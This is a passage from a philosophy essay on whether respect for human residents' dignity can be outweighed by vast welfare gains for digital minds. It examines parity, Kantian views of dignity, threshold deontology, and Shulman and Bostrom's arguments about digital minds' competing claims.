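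Smith himself proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, whatever their probability. The poisoned pill is no more abnormal than any other pill, so we should take it seriously. Threats behind a signed contract might be abnormal enough to ignore in a well-run state. This proposal has some appeal for a defender of dignity, because a government couldn't excuse the removals by holding a lottery among many towns. But the protection then depends on how normal abuses are, and a government could ignore a risk to its citizens as long as its officials usually behaved well.

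Ceilings allow for small risks without a separate threshold, as the table of probabilities shows. With ceilings of 8 and 12 units, some gain is large enough to outweigh the risk whenever the chance of removal is below eight in nine. But the largest risk that a gain can outweigh shrinks as digital welfare grows. If digital minds already enjoy a trillion good years, further welfare can add only about 0.008 units on the less generous weighing, while a removal counts as a loss of 9. No further gain then outweighs a risk greater than about one in 1,100. In a world with enough digital welfare, every policy with a noticeable risk to someone's dignity would be on a par with its alternatives or worse.

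Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give rights and justice great but finite weight. Only extreme circumstances would then outweigh them, and the weight of a risk would be proportional to its probability. In the land case, this means the rates are finite and share a common ceiling, so there is no longer parity.

### If the gain were relief from suffering

So far the gain has consisted of good years. Suppose instead that the computing site would spare digital minds from agony. Defenders of persistent parity have to decide whether any amount of relief could outweigh the removals.

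If defenders of parity think no gain in digital welfare could ever be large enough to break it, they must say that removing 10,000 people is on a par with letting a trillion minds suffer for a thousand years. Some thinkers have accepted claims this strong. Huemer notes that Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering. But most people who take dignity seriously also accept that the police may drag people out of their homes to save others from a fire. Huemer also points out that Parfit argued that no quantity of lesser goods makes up for losing the best things in life, but left open whether relieving great suffering matters as much as preserving those things.

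The more plausible answer is that relief from agony can outweigh the removals but good years can't. The defender must then explain the difference, perhaps by saying that suffering makes an urgent claim on others, while nobody has an urgent claim to further happiness. This view is respectable, but it has little to do with the residents' dignity. It also allows another series of small steps, from relief of torture through relief of chronic pain and mild discomfort to a slightly better year for a mind that was already content. By the earlier reasoning, somewhere in the series is a pain for which enough relief would outweigh the removals, next to a very slightly milder one for which no amount of relief would.

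This answer also protects the residents less than it seems to. Suppose one in every million years the site provides is a year of relief from agony, and a million of these years of relief outweigh the removals on every admissible weighing. Then W is better than H when *w* exceeds a trillion. The surveyed experts' doubts about digital welfare suggest that a very large population of digital minds could well contain suffering that more computing power would relieve.

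### If the beneficiaries were human

Suppose next that the land is for a laboratory that will cure a childhood disease. If each child saved gains 70 good years, a gain of ten billion good years means saving about 143 million children. On the lexical or unbounded model, removing the residents to save these children is on a par with leaving the residents in place and letting all the children die.

A defender may accept this and treat all beneficiaries alike. The position is consistent, but few people will find it credible. A defender who rejects it needs to explain why a gain that would be decisive for humans can never be decisive for digital minds. One reason might be that the children already exist, while the computing site would create new beings. This distinction between saving and creating lives would apply equally to a human settlement that led to more births, and it would not apply if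 the site kept existing digital minds from being deleted.

Another possible reason is that fellow citizens share one another's burdens, and the residents may one day benefit from someone else's sacrifice. But this reason would treat children in a distant country the same way as digital minds. It would also stop applying if digital minds joined the society that asked for the sacrifice.

The defender might say instead that a good year counts for less in a digital mind's life than in a human one. If it counts a thousandth as much, every exchange rate rises a thousandfold, and a highest rate of 100 million good years becomes 100 billion. Doubt about whether digital minds feel anything also raises the rates, so that a one-in-ten chance that they do would raise them tenfold. Any finite discount only delays the point at which W becomes better. For parity to persist with digital beneficiaries but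 end with human ones, the discount must be infinite, so that no number of good digital years matches a sufficiently large human gain. The low value placed on digital lives would then protect the residents, whose dignity would count for no more against a digital gain than against a human one.

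## Can dignity be kept out of the comparison?

Every position so far has compared H and W in overall moral value, which is why the size of the gain has been a recurring problem. Many people who care about dignity would say that we should never have weighed it against good years at all. If they are right, defenders of dignity don't need parity, persistent or otherwise.

### Price and dignity

The idea of keeping dignity out of the comparison comes from Kant. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a "realm of ends", an ideal community of rational beings who live under laws they give themselves, where everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, and wit has an "affective price"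 because people enjoy it. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Kant extends the status of an end in itself to every rational being, so a digital mind capable of morality would have dignity too.

When Kant says that what has dignity has "no equivalent", he may mean only that its loss is irreplaceable, and the right choice can still involve an irreplaceable loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Griffin's point about this with ice cream. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla instead of one of chocolate may feel that nothing replaces the chocolate, even if they clearly prefer the vanilla. Similarly, the residents' loss could be irreplaceable even if W is better. A defender of dignity therefore needs a stronger reading of Kant to show that no number of good years could make up for removing the residents.

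One such reading is that dignity has infinite value. No finite number of good years could then outweigh it, but removing 10,000 people would be no worse than removing one, since both losses would be infinite. We could avoid this by ranking outcomes first by how many people suffer a violation of their dignity, as a lexical weighing might. Ralf Bader, a Kant scholar, argues in *The dignity of humanity* that infinite value would at best stop us from trading persons for mere things, not from trading persons for other persons. This objection applies to the ranking too. If the aim is to have as few violations as possible, a government should remove 10,000 people whenever this prevents the forced removal of 20,000 elsewhere. Bader quotes Nozick's remark that Kant would then have told us to *minimise* the use of people merely as means, which is not what Kant wrote.

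### Worth that does not add up

Other Kantians say that persons have incomparable worth, a view that Kerstein (2024) calls Orthodox Kantianism in *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources*. On this view, one person is worth more than all the wealth in Silicon Valley, and no group of persons has more worth than any other group, whatever their sizes. "Incomparable" has a different meaning here from the one it has had so far, because the worth of persons can be compared with the value of things and trumps it. Orthodox Kantians reject adding the worth of persons together.

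On this view the number of good years makes no difference, but refusing to add has implications in other cases that are hard to accept. Kerstein imagines a single ventilator that would let a 13-year-old live for decades or a 60-year-old live for a few years. Orthodox Kantianism requires a lottery, because giving the ventilator to the child without one would imply that the child has more worth. Orthodox Kantianism also implies that saving 50,000 people instead of five, on the grounds that many have more worth than a few, would violate the dignity of the five. Walden, in *Incomparable Numbers*, also argues that the value of persons is incomparable, and considers what this implies for a rescuer who can save either one person or two.

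Kerstein prefers a weaker idea, which he calls preeminent worth. On this view, no amount of anything other than persons is worth as much as one person, but twenty persons can be worth more than one. Keeping persons in existence for longer also honours their worth, so we may give the child the ventilator without a lottery.

This protects the residents only if the beneficiaries are not persons. Kerstein counts a being as a person if it is self-aware, has set and pursued ends, and can act on moral principles even at a cost to itself. Nothing in that list excludes a machine. If the site would save ten billion such minds from deletion, concern for the worth of persons may favour building it, and the case gets stronger as the number of minds grows. Kerstein gives priority to a ban on using people merely as means, but it isn't obvious that the ban applies, because the government wants the residents'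 land and the residents are only an obstacle to getting it.

### Dignity as a status

The most radical reading is that dignity is not a value. Hill (1994), in *Respect for Humanity*, goes part of the way, calling dignity an "unconditional and nonquantitative" value that sets firm limits on what people may do to each other even in a good cause. People don't earn it and can't forfeit it. Sensen (2009), in *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, argues that Kant uses "dignity" for the elevation of one thing above another, as when he speaks of a monarch's dignity over his subjects. On this reading, human beings are raised above the rest of nature because they are free. In a later book, Sensen adds that for Kant the duty to respect people doesn't follow from their dignity, because that duty is an unconditional command of reason.

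On Bader's reading of Kant, dignity and value do not belong on one scale. Only states of affairs, such as someone's being happy, are good, and their goodness gives us a reason to bring them about. A person is not a state of affairs. She already exists when we decide what to do, and her status limits how we may treat her. So dignity is "above price" without being worth more than things that have a price.

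If this is right, the government may have to admit that W is the better outcome, perhaps as soon as *w* passes 50,000 and W has more total welfare than H. The removals would still be wrong, and no number of extra good years could make up for that, because their wrongness doesn't come from a shortfall in value. This is the firmest answer to the growth of *w* of any position in the debate, but it gives up the claim that parity was supposed to secure, that W is not better than H.

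The government doesn't wrong the minds by refusing to build, either. Kant thinks we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, but Bader stresses that this is a wide duty, leaving us latitude about when and how much to help. A theory that treated both happiness and dignity as values to promote would have trouble explaining that latitude.

Keeping dignity out of the comparison is a problem for beings that lack it. On Bader's reading of Kant, dignity requires the capacity to act morally, not just the ability to set and pursue goals. Animals lack this capacity, and so might most digital minds. We wouldn't have to take their wishes into account when we ask whether everyone could act as we propose to. A trillion minds that can suffer but can't reason morally would then have no claim to respect. Few people today will accept this about animals. A defender of dignity can add a separate duty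 to relieve suffering, but then has to say what happens when this duty conflicts with the residents' dignity.

### Offers that insult

Raz refuses the comparison for a different reason, which concerns relationships. In his example, someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and people usually react to such offers with indignation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz traces this indignation to the symbolic significance of judging that companionship and money are incommensurable. Making that judgement is part of being someone's companion, so the incommensurability is constitutive of the relationship.

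Similarly, a government that asks how many good years a family's home is worth may already have stopped treating the family as fellow citizens.

In Raz's example, raising the offer doesn't help, and a larger sum may even be more insulting. But this seems to depend on the offer being money. Suppose someone leaves their spouse for a month to lead a rescue that saves a thousand children. Nobody would infer that this person is incapable of companionship, and a spouse who objected would seem selfish. The welfare of digital minds is more like the children's lives than the money, since it belongs to third parties. So the example gives little reason to think the size of *w* is irrelevant in the land case.

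The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how serious Chang's objection about social conventions is for Raz. The objection matters more here than it does for marriage, because respect for the residents, unlike marriage, is not optional. Raz's account also does not let us say that the removals are wrong. If taking the money is not against reason, as he holds, then choosing the computing site is not against reason either. The strongest criticism his account allows is that the government has made itself incapable of a valuable relationship with its citizens.

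### Comparisons that serve no purpose

Elizabeth Anderson starts from an account of goodness itself. For her, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and we value different things in different ways. We make comparisons for practical purposes. If comparing the overall value of two goods would serve no purpose, then on her view the claim that one is better is neither true nor false. She describes three ways in which this can happen:

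- The comparison may be pointless. Ranking every work of art by its aesthetic value would be a boring and foolish project.
- We may do better to follow a whim, as when we decide how to spend a lazy Sunday afternoon.
- The goods may play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them head to head makes no sense. Suppose you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. You would ask what you owe to your mother and what you owe to your friend, and the overall value of each would not come into it.

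Chang replies that we do sometimes need comparisons that Anderson considers pointless, for example when a museum can afford only one of two paintings, and that we should leave few choices to whim. The claim about different roles depends on the assumption that two goods are comparable only if they share some value, which Chang denies.

Only Anderson's third point bears on the land case, because forced removal is worth thinking about and should not be decided on a whim. On her approach, the government would ask what it owes the residents and what it owes the minds. That is a sensible way to deliberate, and it could lead the government to conclude that the removals are wrong. But the obligations would then explain why they are wrong, and we could accept those obligations whether or not H and W are comparable.

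The size of the gain probably still matters, too. If the computing site would produce only a hundred good years, nobody has a reason to work out how they compare with 10,000 homes, but if it would cure a childhood disease, officials have an urgent reason to do so. On an account that ties the truth of comparisons to their usefulness, higher stakes make it more likely that the comparison is true or false. And if "W is better" is neither true nor false, a defender of dignity can't assert that W is not better. As with the vagueness view, they can say only that "W is better" isn't true.

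### Constraints that give way

The firmest of these positions treats dignity as a status that constrains what a government may do. Most people want exceptions to any such constraint. They accept, for instance, that the police may drag people from their homes to save others from a fire. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, defends a version that allows exceptions, called threshold deontology. Under this view, constraints hold, whatever the benefits of breaking them, until the consequences of respecting them become terrible enough.

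The table compares it with the earlier model of parity, in which the admissible exchange rates run from 100,000 to 100 million good years. For simplicity, it counts good years of any kind towards the threshold.

| Good years in W | Parity with rates up to 100 million | Constraint with a threshold of 100 million | Constraint with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | H is better | Removals are wrong | Removals are wrong |
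| 1 million | Either choice is reasonable | Removals are wrong | Removals are wrong |
| 10 billion | W is better | Removals are permissible | Removals are wrong |

With a gain of one million good years, the constraint protects the residents better than parity does, because the government may not remove them even if it wants to. With a gain of ten billion, the constraint gives them no protection. The same happens with any finite threshold once *w* is large enough, and with any finite ceiling on the exchange rates.

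A threshold also raises the question of whether it should depend on how many people are removed. If the constraint against removing 10,000 people stops applying at 100 million good years, the constraint against removing one household should presumably stop applying at a smaller gain. In proportion, a household of four would lose its protection at 40,000 good years. If the threshold is instead the same for a household as for the town, it is hard to see what protects everyone else once the gain is large enough to justify removing the household. Bounded parity forced a similar choice.

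Larry Alexander, another philosopher of law, has raised two objections to thresholds. The first is that any particular number seems arbitrary when a slightly higher or lower one would do as well. The second is that thresholds have strange effects on choices made just below them. Suppose the site would save digital minds from deletion, and their combined loss would be ten good years short of the threshold. The government may not remove the residents. But if somebody endangers one more mind with twenty good years to lose, the total passes the threshold and the government may remove the residents to save all the minds. An official who wants the site built then has a reason to endanger another mind. Parity with a ceiling has the same odd effect at its upper edge, though the change there is less abrupt because removing the residents was already a reasonable choice.

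Defenders of thresholds have a reply that defenders of bounded parity don't usually make. Thresholds are normally meant for disasters, such as mass deaths, and it is no disaster if happy minds never come to exist or contented ones miss out on further happiness. If only disasters count towards the threshold, good years of that kind could increase for ever without reaching it. This is a principled answer to the original problem, and it explains a common reaction to the land case better than most theories of value do. It fails once the site would prevent deletion or agony on a large scale, because those harms can add up to a disaster of any size. A defender could then drop the threshold altogether, but would have to forbid even the rescue from the fire, and would face the problem of risk that Jackson and Smith raised for absolutist theories.

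### Claims that break no constraint

Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if we accepted a constraint with no threshold, and no government ever forced anyone from their home, conflicts over scarce goods would remain. Without any violation of rights, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims to state aid, natural resources and other such goods, which would reduce what humans could defensibly claim for themselves.

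A small change to the land case shows this. Suppose the 10,000 residents rent their homes from the state on leases that expire this year, and the government can either renew the leases or rent the land to the computing site. If it chooses the site, the residents have to leave, but nobody has overridden a decision that was theirs to make. Or suppose the residents own their homes, but the site outbids them for water and electricity until the town empties. In both versions, a constraint against forced removal does not apply, and the government has to decide whose claim to the land or the water is stronger. If it decides by comparing welfare, the minds win once *w* is large enough.

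If dignity is treated as a constraint, we can only judge whether anyone has broken it. Someone who weighs dignity against welfare can say a little more, because they can count it as a partial loss of dignity when people become dependent on the goodwill of others or lose a community they had every reason to rely on.

Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to expect digital minds' claims to be strong. Companies may delete older minds and replace them with newer editions that earn more on the same hardware. The older minds could be psychologically mature and capable of very long lives, yet expect to exist only briefly. If it is a great misfortune to die young when one could have lived long, they have an urgent claim to the resources that would keep them running. Democratic principles also support digital minds' claims. Minds that reproduce quickly could become an enormous majority of voters and control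 taxes, transfer payments and property law, even though each human would still have a vote.

Some limits on these claims would not discriminate against digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, so they may restrict the copying of digital minds too. Someone who made copies of themselves might also have to share a single vote with them. Giving human claims extra weight just because they are human is harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds who work among us as administrators or assistants may be closer to us socially than humans on the other side of the world.

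Kantian ideas about sharing scarce resources apply when nobody breaks a constraint, but they offer the residents limited help. In *Saving Lives and Respecting Persons*, Bognar and Kerstein (2010) find that the view that all persons have equal worth is compatible with at least three ways of choosing whom to save. A power shortage, for example, might force a choice between 10,000 humans who depend on medical equipment and ten billion digital persons who will otherwise be lost for good.

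- We could toss a coin, which gives each group a 50% chance.
- We could hold a lottery weighted by numbers, which gives the humans a chance of about one in a million.
- We could match the claims one against one until the humans' claims run out, and then save the digital persons because theirs remain.

Only the coin toss gives the humans a chance that doesn't shrink as the number of minds grows. But the coin would also give one digital person the same chance as all 10,000 humans.
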